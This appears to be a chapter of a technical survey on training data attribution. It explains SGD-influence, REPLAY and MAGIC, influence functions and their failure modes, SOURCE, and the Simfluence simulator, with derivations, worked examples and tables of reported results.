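Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this attribution method in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to help people without expert knowledge find harmful training examples. Influence functions assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but engineers often stop a network early, when its error on held-out data is lowest. Hara and colleagues therefore defined SGD-influence as the difference in parameters between the original run and one that has the same starting point and minibatches but skips the example every time it comes up. They estimate the contribution from each use of the example with the product above, then add up the contributions. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use the name SGD-influence for the estimate and derive a counterpart for AdamW.

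The algorithm saves the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples at every training step. It then goes backward through the saved steps, updating a vector that starts as the query gradient. At each step, it takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of every example in the minibatch, which gives those examples' contributions, and then multiplies the vector by (I − ηH). Automatic differentiation can compute the product of H and a vector directly, so the algorithm never has to build H, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

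To check the estimates, Hara and colleagues used training sets of only 200 examples, so they could rerun SGD without each one. The data came from Adult (census records), 20Newsgroups (online posts, here about two kinds of computer) and MNIST (only the digits 1 and 7). They trained a logistic regression and a small network with two layers of eight units, and measured the effect on the average loss over 200 validation examples. The table shows how well the estimated and true rankings agreed, as Kendall's τ averaged over 100 random samples of the data.

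| Dataset | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence functions | Network, SGD-influence | Network, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case, but the test favors it, because influence functions estimate how the lowest-loss solution would change rather than how this particular run would. The network results are less impressive than the rest, with agreement down to 0.45 on two of the three datasets after only 100 steps.

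Their theory points to the same weakness. When the loss is not convex, as in neural networks, their upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if longer runs use smaller learning rates. The bound also depends on how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. If the Hessian were constant, the estimate for an example used once would be exact, as it was in the bus model.

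They also tested SGD-influence on its intended use, finding harmful training images to remove. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on 50,000 MNIST or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, deleted the images it rated most harmful, and retrained. With 100 images deleted, test error fell in 25 of 30 repetitions on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Deleting random images, or images chosen by either of two outlier detectors, produced no statistically significant improvement. One of the detectors tended to choose images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while SGD-influence chose images with confusing shapes.

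Going back through only the last epoch worked about as well as going back through all 20. However, the main version of this experiment used the comparison most favourable to that shortcut, because the retrained networks skipped the deleted images only in the last epoch. Bae and colleagues note that covering only the last epoch can't show what an example did at the beginning of training.

### Why the trajectory is expensive to keep

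One can calculate the same product from either end. Forward differentiation starts from an example's shift and multiplies it by each factor as training proceeds. It needs no record of earlier states, but it must store a separate shift for every training example, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. For 50,000 images, that means updating 50,000 extra vectors at every step.

Reverse differentiation starts from the query gradient and applies the factors in the opposite order, as Hara and colleagues do. A single backward sweep gives the effect of every training example on one query. This suits attribution, where there are usually far more training examples than queries. But the sweep needs the training states from last to first, the reverse of the order in which training produces them.

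Saving the state at every step quickly becomes impractical. AdamW's state has three numbers for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters needs 12 gigabytes per state at four bytes per number. A run of 10,000 steps would fill 120 terabytes. SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, instead approximates the product from a few checkpoints. Another alternative is to invert each training step to recover the earlier states from the final one, but ordinary SGD steps are not generally invertible, and even when they are, rounding errors can make the recovered states inaccurate.

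### Recomputing states with REPLAY

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) run the backward sweep exactly without storing every state. They compute metagradients, the gradients of a trained model's output with respect to something chosen before training, such as the weight of each training example, the pixels of an image or the learning rate at each step.

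The REPLAY algorithm saves some of the states and recomputes the others when the sweep reaches them. This requires training to be deterministic, with the data order, the random changes to images and every other source of randomness fixed, so that restarting from a saved state reproduces the same later states.

For a run of 10,000 steps, REPLAY might first save every thousandth state. The backward sweep needs the last states first, so REPLAY restarts training from step 9,000 and saves every hundredth state. It then restarts from step 9,900 and saves every tenth state, and finally from step 9,990 and saves every state. The sweep goes back through those ten steps, then REPLAY deletes their states and restarts from step 9,980 to recompute the ten before them. It repeats this process until the sweep reaches the start of training.

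This requires at most about 40 saved states at a time, or 480 gigabytes in the example above instead of 120 terabytes, but the recomputation takes about as many training steps as four extra runs. Splitting the run into a different number of segments changes the balance between storage and computation. With k segments at each level and T steps in total, storage grows with k × log(T) and the extra computation with T × log(T), where the logarithms are to base k.

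Each step of the backward sweep also takes more computation than a training step, because it has to differentiate the training step's own gradient calculation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also requires higher numerical precision and can't use some of the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

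### Making training smooth enough

Even an exact derivative can fail to predict the effect of a change to training. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite, and the others were generally no help in improving the training setup. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that in a smooth procedure, doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. If the effect varies erratically instead, the derivative at one weight gives almost no information about the effect of even a small change, and removing the example is a fairly large one.

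Engstrom and colleagues test for smoothness by training three times: once normally, once with a small change to the training setup, and once with double that change. They score each parameter 1 if both halves of the change moved it in the same direction and −1 if the second half reversed the first. The smoothness score is the average of these, with more weight on parameters that moved further overall. For example, suppose one parameter ends the three runs at 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04, and another ends them at 1.00, 1.02 and 0.99. The first scores 1 and moved 0.04 overall, while the second scores −1 and moved 0.01, so the smoothness score is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.05 = 0.6.

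They used this test to choose between versions of a training procedure for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. It helped to make the network wider, to scale down its final output and to put batch normalization (a layer that standardises values across a minibatch) before the nonlinear functions instead of after them. The most accurate procedures weren't always smooth, but the smoothest ones were nearly as accurate.

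With Adam and AdamW, part of the trouble comes from dividing by the square root of v, the running average of squared gradients. The derivative of a square root is huge near zero. When v is 10⁻¹², the derivative is 500,000. Adding 10⁻⁶ to v before taking the root reduces it to about 500.

Because of these changes, the method measures how examples affect a model trained with a modified procedure, which may differ from the one someone wanted to understand. One experiment suggests that the effects partly carry over to standard training. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to do as much damage as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under the smoothed procedure, and from 92.8% to 82.6% when they used the same images in a standard one.

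### From metagradients to MAGIC

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY to compute attribution scores. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and asks how the query loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. The procedure is:

1. Train the model with the initial parameters and data order fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final state.
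3. Go backwards through training with REPLAY. At each step, record how the weight of each example in the minibatch affects the query loss through that step, then carry the gradient back to the previous state.
4. Add up each example's contributions over all the steps.

For plain SGD, this gives the same slope as Hara and colleagues' backward sweep. For AdamW, MAGIC also carries the gradient back through m and v. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method to imitation learning, where a system learns to act from recorded demonstrations, and assigns one weight to each demonstration.

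To predict the query loss without a group of training examples, MAGIC subtracts their scores from the original loss. If the original loss is 2.00 and two examples have scores of −0.03 and +0.01, the predicted loss without both is 2.00 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 2.02. One backward sweep is therefore enough to predict how removing any subset would affect the loss on that query.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings by deleting random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. The LDS values below are for deleting 1% of the data. The baselines are TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear model around its final parameters, and EK-FAC, which computes influence functions with an approximate Hessian.

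| Model | Training data | Training length | Queries | MAGIC's LDS | Baselines' LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 12 epochs (600 steps) | 50 test images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | 4,608 Wikitext passages of 512 tokens | 4 epochs | 50 test passages | Close to 1 (graph only) | Weak (graph only) |
| Gemma-2B | About 270,000 instructions with answers | Not stated | 32 exam questions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

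MAGIC also predicted the actual sizes of the losses. The baselines' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph. MAGIC's LDS declined as they deleted more of the data, up to 20%, because a slope measured with all the data present is less accurate for larger changes to the dataset.

The gap between MAGIC and the baselines is partly due to the test's design. The test repeats one training run, and MAGIC differentiates exactly that run, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC don't take the data order into account. Predicting the average over new runs would require running MAGIC with several random seeds and averaging the results. The deleted subsets were also random, so these scores don't show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group chosen for its large influence, which users often want to know.

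The language-model experiments cover only fine-tuning. They start from GPT-2 and Gemma-2B after their original training, so they don't attribute behaviour to the text the models first learned from. For Gemma-2B, the experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attributed part are enough to make the rest of training smooth, but data used in those first steps then gets no score.

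MAGIC needs a separate backward sweep for each query. A sweep takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. For a single CIFAR-10 image, the sweep took about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But the computation TRAK and EK-FAC need stays roughly the same as queries are added. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to recover the metagradients of many queries together. Wang and colleagues' data value embeddings use an approximation to separate out the part of the calculation that doesn't depend on the query, so that part only has to be done once.

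Factors larger than 1 become a problem again in longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by about 0.5% per step and overflowed before reaching the start of a roughly 30,000-step run.

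## Influence functions and what they leave out of training

Unlike unrolling, influence functions require only the finished model, not a record of the training run. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to machine learning.

The derivation starts at the lowest point of the training loss. The average gradient over the training data is zero there, because otherwise another step could lower the loss further. Now take a small amount of weight, ε, away from example i. The loss to minimize becomes the average loss minus ε times the loss on i, so at the new minimum

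average gradient − ε × g(i) = 0

The average gradient was zero at the old minimum. After a small shift in the parameters it is about H × shift, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Substituting this gives

shift ≈ ε × H⁻¹ × g(i)

H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian, which divides each direction by its curvature. Each of the N examples has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to 1/N. The dot product with the query gradient then gives the influence function:

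change in query loss without the example ≈ (1/N) × g(q) · H⁻¹ g(i)

In the bus model, the lowest loss is at θ = 5.333, where the gradient on A is −2.667. The curvature is 1 and there are three examples, so the influence estimate is that removing A lowers θ by 0.889. Removing A actually lowers it by 1.333. The estimate is too small because removing A also removes a third of the curvature, and dividing 0.889 by the remaining two-thirds gives 1.333. With 50,000 examples, this error would be negligible for any one of them, but it matters for groups. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* reports that adding up influence estimates tends to understate the effect of removing a group of related examples.

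This formula differs from the dot product that gives the effect of a single step because it includes the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would hardly affect the loss on the rest of the data, an example that pulls in that direction has a large influence. They demonstrated this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images of a 7 harmed the model's performance on a test image of a 7. The full formula identified these images, but without H⁻¹ every training image of a 7 appeared to help.

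Nobody can invert the Hessian of a network with millions of parameters directly. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the query gradient, once for each query, and take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. One way to compute the product is to add up a series:

H⁻¹ g(q) = g(q) + (I − H) g(q) + (I − H)² g(q) + …

This works if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. Each term contains one more factor of (I − H) than the last, and an SGD step with a learning rate of 1 multiplies a shift by the same factor. The inverse Hessian therefore gives the same result as unrolling an endless training run in which the curvature never changes.

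Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tried a convolutional network and concluded that the estimates were still informative, but for that network they retrained from the finished parameters instead of from scratch.

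### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training reached it, and that the model trained on one fixed dataset. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters can meet all three conditions, but deep networks usually meet none of them.

A network with more parameters than training examples has many solutions that fit the data equally well. The loss then has zero curvature in some directions, so the Hessian H has no inverse. Which solution training reaches depends on the initial parameters, the data order and the optimizer, none of which appear in the influence function formula.

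When engineers stop training early, the average gradient isn't zero, and the curvature can be negative in some directions.

Language models are trained in several stages, such as general text followed by instructions. An influence function computed on the combined data treats the final parameters as optimal for all of it, even though the model may have partly forgotten the earlier stage. It also cannot represent removing an example from only one stage.

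Researchers make the calculation possible with two changes. They replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add a damping constant, λ, to every curvature, so H⁻¹ becomes (G + λI)⁻¹. Damping prevents division by zero but changes what the formula estimates. With λ = 0.1, for example, the formula divides the gradient's component along a direction of curvature 0.01 by 0.11 instead of 0.01, which reduces that direction's weight from 100 to about 9.

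### What the estimates describe in practice

Several studies had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks, and some researchers concluded that the method was fragile. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch to five sources.

| Source of mismatch | What differs |
|---|---|
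| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from random parameters, but influence functions describe a change near the finished ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | Training an unfinished model for longer would change it even if nobody removed an example |
| Linearization error | The formula extends a slope in a straight line |
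| Solver error | The inverse-Hessian product is only approximate |

The warm-start gap appears even in the bus model with a second parameter for rain. Suppose the training data are one dry day with a 10-minute delay and one rainy day with a 14-minute delay. The trained model has a base of 10 minutes and adds 4 for rain. Without the dry day, any two parameters that sum to 14 fit the data. Retraining from zero raises both equally and ends with 7 and 7, so the dry-day prediction falls from 10 to 7. Retraining from the finished parameters changes nothing, because 10 and 4 still fit the rainy day perfectly. The influence function also estimates no change, because the finished model has no error on the dry day and that example's gradient is therefore zero.

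The original bus model shows the non-convergence gap. Its training run stopped at θ = 5.063, short of the minimum at 5.333. Removing A and continuing training to the lowest loss lowers θ by 1.063, to 4. But continued training with A would have raised θ by 0.271, so removing A itself lowers θ by 1.333. Bae, Ng and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than this kind of retraining because they exclude that effect.

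They measured the five components in classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modeling. In every task, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. The linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They therefore proposed a different target for the estimates, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished parameters, θˢ, and finds the parameters that minimize

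distance from the old predictions + (λ/2) × |θ − θˢ|² − (1/N) × loss on the example

The distance term measures how far the predictions have moved, averaged over the training data. It uses a Bregman divergence derived from the loss, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The PBRF thus describes how the trained model would change if we made it worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

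Influence functions matched the PBRF well in networks where they failed to match retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues point out that the PBRF can still identify mislabelled or influential examples. It is a good target for measuring how the finished model depends on an example, but it is less suitable for finding out which examples the model learned something from. The dry day, for instance, determined how the model divided 14 minutes between two parameters, yet its estimated influence is zero.

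The PBRF is now a common justification for damped influence functions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on it when weighting the examples used for activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations. In that weighting, the inverse Hessian gives more weight to influence on the intended concept and less to directions that would disturb the model broadly.

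### Scaling up to language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer's curvature separately and assumes a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC replaces a trillion entries of the Hessian with two matrices of a million entries each and a million corrected curvature values. Researchers compute these once for a model and reuse them for every query.

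Finding the most influential training text still requires computing a gradient for every candidate passage. Grosse and colleagues could reduce the number of candidates by first filtering for passages that shared distinctive words with the query, but this filter can miss influential text that is worded differently. They also restricted the calculation to the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, leaving out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this restriction on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time for computing influence scores by about a quarter.

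Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF. This comparison shows how well EK-FAC captures a finished model's local response, but not whether removing a document before training would have had the predicted effect. They also studied only pretrained models, so their results don't cover later fine-tuning.

More computation can't make EK-FAC more accurate, because its error comes from its assumptions. Summing the series for H⁻¹ has no such limit, but can take thousands of iterations. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called ASTRA. Its first iteration gives the EK-FAC answer, and each later one measures the remaining error with the actual Gauss–Newton Hessian and uses EK-FAC to correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

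They tested ASTRA on small regression and image networks and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, by retraining on random halves of the data. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which probably explains its low score there. These scores aren't comparable with MAGIC's 0.96, which came from removing 1% of the data and repeating a single run.

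The improvement can be consistent with Bae, Ng and colleagues' finding that solver error is small. They were explaining the distance from leave-one-out retraining, whereas the LDS measures how well a method ranks the outcomes for large subsets. A solver error that is small compared with the other gaps can still change that ranking.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that nearly flat directions matter a great deal for accuracy. When they calculated influence on MNIST and FashionMNIST using only the directions with higher curvature, the LDS dropped substantially. The series for H⁻¹ converges much faster in these directions than in the flat ones. Stopping it after J iterations with a step size of α has about the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). The same relation holds between real training and influence functions.

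### Deriving SOURCE

SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues, starts from unrolling but replaces individual steps with averages. It divides training into a few segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradient on each example and the Hessian as constant within each segment.

Consider one segment of K steps. With randomly chosen minibatches of B examples, an example appears B/N times per step on average, and each appearance shifts the parameters by (η/B) × g(i) when we leave it out. The average shift per step is therefore (η/N) × g(i). As in unrolling, every later step multiplies the shift by (I − ηH). The contribution from the last step remains whole, the one before it has gone through one factor, and the earliest has gone through K − 1. Adding them up gives

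shift = (η/N) × [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(K−1)] × g(i)

This is a geometric series, so it has a short formula:

shift = (1/N) × [I − (I − ηH)^K] × H⁻¹ × g(i)

For a single direction with curvature σ, leaving aside the 1/N, the gradient gets a weight of

(1 − (1 − ησ)^K) / σ ≈ (1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

In a steep direction, the exponential is close to zero and the weight is about 1/σ, as in an influence function. In a very flat direction, the weight is about ηK, which is the total length of the steps with no correction for curvature. A damped influence function with

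λ = 1 / (ηK)

has the weight 1/(σ + λ), which has the same two limits. One segment of SOURCE is therefore roughly an influence function with a damping constant set by the learning rate and the number of steps, a value that researchers otherwise have to tune by hand. SOURCE does, however, average gradients and Hessians over the segment instead of taking them only from the final model.

The model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 trains for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but the example now appears throughout the run instead of once at the start. The implied damping is 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1.

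| Method | Weight at curvature 1 | Weight at curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step effects added up, as in TracIn | 10 | 10 |
| SOURCE with one segment | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1 | 100 |

The undamped influence function gives the flat direction a weight of 100 because it assumes that training has reached the minimum. After 100 steps, the model has covered about a tenth of the distance to the minimum in that direction. If training went on for 10,000 steps, SOURCE's weight would also be about 100. TracIn's weight is nearly right in the flat direction but ten times too large in the steep one.

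Suppose again that the example's gradient is (1, 1) and the query's is (5, 0.1). SOURCE attributes 16% of the total effect to the flat direction, compared with 67% for the undamped influence function and 2% for TracIn. The three methods could therefore rank training examples quite differently even from identical gradients.

Later segments reduce the shifts from earlier ones. If r is the shift that builds up within a segment and S is the matrix (I − ηH)^K for that segment, three segments give

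total shift = r₃ + S₃ r₂ + S₃ S₂ r₁

For example, suppose the model above trains for another 100 steps on a second dataset, with the same curvatures and learning rate. The first-stage example is no longer used, so its weights fall from 1.0 and 9.5 to about 0.00005 and 8.6. An ordinary influence function can't represent this decline.

Bae, Lin and colleagues normally run SOURCE on six checkpoints grouped into three segments, and approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, because SOURCE computes the curvature and all the training gradients at each checkpoint. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first and takes about three times as much computation as influence functions. SOURCE also requires the checkpoints, learning rates and step counts, which developers often don't publish with a finished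 model.

SOURCE's main weakness is that it treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each segment. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that both may change drastically when a large language model is first trained, so accurate estimates could require many more segments. The averaging also removes the order of the data within a segment, so SOURCE can distinguish an example in the first segment from one in the last, but not an early example from a late one in the same segment.

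### Tests of SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues first tested models trained close to convergence on a single dataset, a setting where influence functions should do well. The table gives the LDS for a three-layer network trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. They obtained the ground truth by retraining the network on random halves of that data.

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
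|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA follows the training run step by step but sets the curvature to zero, so earlier shifts never shrink. Its low score suggests that a detailed record of the trajectory helps little without a good estimate of the Hessian. SOURCE also had the highest LDS on the other tasks, except on CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten models.

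However, the influence functions in this comparison used damping of only 10⁻⁸, which may have given flat directions far more weight than 20 epochs of training justified. Some of SOURCE's advantage could therefore come from damping that any influence function can use. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues later gave influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies, and found that more accurate inverse-Hessian products improved both methods in most settings.

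The second test used unconverged models. Bae, Lin and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in FashionMNIST and in Concrete, a dataset on concrete strength, and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions now did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. Short training had a similar effect on linear models, whose loss has a single minimum. SOURCE's lead over influence functions was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training went on. When the researchers solved for the exact minimum instead, influence functions predicted the outcomes very well. Stopping early is therefore enough to make influence functions less accurate, even when the other assumptions hold.

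In the first two-stage experiment, a network learned from digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then from digits rotated by 30 degrees. Each method had to predict how removing first-stage images would affect the final model on the 30-degree digits. In the second experiment, a network learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then from art paintings. Influence functions and TRAK had to pool the data from both stages, while SOURCE assigned each stage its own segment and scored higher. In most of the unconverged and two-stage tests, SOURCE with one model beat the other methods with ten.

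Bae, Lin and colleagues also removed the training examples that each method rated most helpful for a correctly classified test example, then retrained the model to see whether it misclassified that test example. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused the most misclassifications, including on CIFAR-10. This is a harder test than removing random subsets, because the method has to find the few examples that matter most. The models in these experiments had at most about 120 million parameters, and the only language-modeling test used fine-tuning.

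### From one model to a distribution of models

SOURCE averages over random data orders, so it estimates only the average change from removing an example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and try to predict how the whole distribution would change without that example. Their method trains several models with different random choices, shifts each by its estimated response to the removal, and compares the original results with the shifted ones.

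An example's influence then depends on how we compare the two distributions. We could use the difference in their means or variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect on the mean was not the one with the largest effect as measured by Wasserstein distance. Removing this second example changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output, and retraining without those images did reduce it.

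They then showed that influence functions can come out of unrolling without assuming a single lowest point. SOURCE's constant-curvature model explains why. Each step shrinks the existing shift and adds a new contribution from the example:

new shift = (I − ηH) × old shift + (η/N) × g(i)

The shift stops changing when these balance, at H × shift = (1/N) × g(i). If every curvature is positive, solving for the shift gives the influence function. In a direction with zero curvature, old shifts don't shrink, so any that the training run has left there remain.

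Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for networks whose curvature changes during training. As training continues, the unrolled response converges to the influence function at the minimum the run reaches, plus an unknown component in the flat directions. Different runs can reach different minima, each with its own influence function.

The proof has several conditions:

- The gradients and curvatures are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and responses don't grow without limit.
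- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps could still cover any distance.
- The run ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss falls away in some direction, the response would grow without limit.
- The example's gradient has no component in the exactly flat directions at the minimum, since it would keep adding to the shift there forever.
- Any curvature at the minima that isn't zero stays above some fixed positive value.
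- Training that starts close to a minimum converges to it quickly enough.

These conditions are much weaker than requiring the loss to have a single lowest point, but they still assume that training runs to completion. A second result replaces SGD with an idealized random process that is more likely to produce parameters with low loss. When that process concentrates almost entirely on the lowest-loss parameters, shifting each model by its influence function is close to the best way to imitate retraining without the example.

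Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared unrolling with influence functions on a small network trained on Concrete. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher at smaller learning rates. The query gradient lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the component that influence functions miss had little effect on the predictions. This supports using influence functions as a substitute for unrolling in a small network after long training. In the example with a curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the two methods would come within 5% of each other after about 3,000 steps. In SOURCE's unconverged tests, training stopped after three epochs, which is probably why influence functions did so badly there.

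## Predicting training runs with learned simulators

Influence functions, SOURCE and MAGIC give each training example one score, and predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. Guu and colleagues argue that this often fails because examples interact during training. The table shows the loss on a query in two invented cases, after training on neither of two examples, only one, or both.

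| | Neither | Only one | Both | Rise from removing one | Sum of the two rises | Rise from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Examples that help only together | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Each near-copy makes the other redundant, so the sum is far too small. In the second row, the model needs both examples, so the sum counts the same improvement twice. Guu and colleagues give the example of a model that can work out that Paris is in Europe only after training on one text that places Paris in France and another that places France in Europe.

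Influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so a hundred documents containing an essential but common fact could each rank below one document with a minor, unique fact. Ideal TracIn tends to give more credit to whichever redundant example came first, as it did with example A in the bus run. A sum of scores is also the same in any order, so it can't predict the effect of reordering the data.

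### Two numbers per example

Guu and colleagues instead propose Simfluence, which predicts the loss on a query after every step of a training run. Its inputs are the query's loss before training and a curriculum, which lists the examples in each minibatch in order. A developer could use it to predict the effect of removing a group of examples, repeating one ten times or moving it to the end of the run.

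The simulator updates the loss with one equation:

L(t) = α × L(t−1) + β

L(t) is the query loss after step t. Each training example has a fitted multiplier and a fitted offset. α is the sum of the multipliers in the minibatch, and β is the sum of the offsets.

In Guu and colleagues' illustration, two examples each have a multiplier of 0.5 and an offset of 0, and the loss starts at 100. With one example per minibatch, the first lowers the loss to 50 and the second lowers it to 25. The second example lowers the loss by 25 instead of 50, and this smaller drop is how the simulator represents redundancy.

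The final loss in that case is 25 in either order. But order matters when one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10. Halving first gives 50 and then 40, while subtracting first gives 90 and then 45.

Fitting these numbers requires records of past runs. With one example per minibatch, each example's multiplier and offset are the slope and intercept of a line relating the loss after a step to the loss before it. In the original bus run, with a 6-minute delay as the query, the two steps on example A took the loss from 18 to 2 and from 1.125 to 0.031. The line through these points has a slope of 0.117 and an intercept of −0.10. For larger minibatches, a single regression with a penalty on large values estimates all the numbers together.

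Fixing α at 1 gives an additive simulator, in which an example changes the loss by the same amount however high the loss is. The best offset for A is then the average of its two changes, −8.55, which is the negative of A's ideal TracIn score, 17.09, divided by its two uses. This offset forecasts badly. It predicts that A's second step would take the loss from 1.125 to −7.42, but this loss can't be negative.

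Checkpoint TracIn is also an additive simulator, with offsets based on gradient products instead of observed changes. Influence functions fit the same pattern if we imagine one extra step on example i after training, with the inverse Hessian in place of the learning rate. To first order, that step changes the query loss by −g(q) · H⁻¹ g(i), which becomes the example's offset.

### Tests on fine-tuning runs

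Guu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, T0 and T5-LMA, on three tasks. The model must choose which sentence plausibly comes next in COPA, decide whether one statement follows from another in RTE, and identify what a pronoun refers to in Winogrande. The researchers either updated all the parameters or used IA3, a method that trains only a small number of them.

For each setting, they did 32 training runs, using 20 to fit the simulator, 2 to choose the penalty strength and 10 to test the predictions. Each COPA or RTE run made four passes through 64 examples drawn at random from a pool of 100. Each Winogrande run made one and a half passes through 1,024 examples from a pool of 1,536.

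The table gives the mean squared error over all steps, and the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual final losses of the queries.

| Task | Model and tuning | Error, additive | Error, full simulator | Correlation, additive | Correlation, full simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | T0, IA3 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RTE | T0, IA3 | 3.10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| COPA | T0, all parameters | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
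| RTE | T0, all parameters | 7.39 | 6.71 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| COPA | T5-LMA, all parameters | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| RTE | T5-LMA, all parameters | 14.53 | 2.29 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande | T5-LMA, all parameters | 7.06 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The multipliers clearly help, since the full simulator beat the additive one in every row. Checkpoint TracIn did even worse. With IA3 tuning, its correlations were 0.47 on COPA and 0.03 on RTE, even when it used every step of all 20 runs. Its errors were also larger, despite Guu and colleagues rescaling its predictions to fit the true losses as closely as possible.

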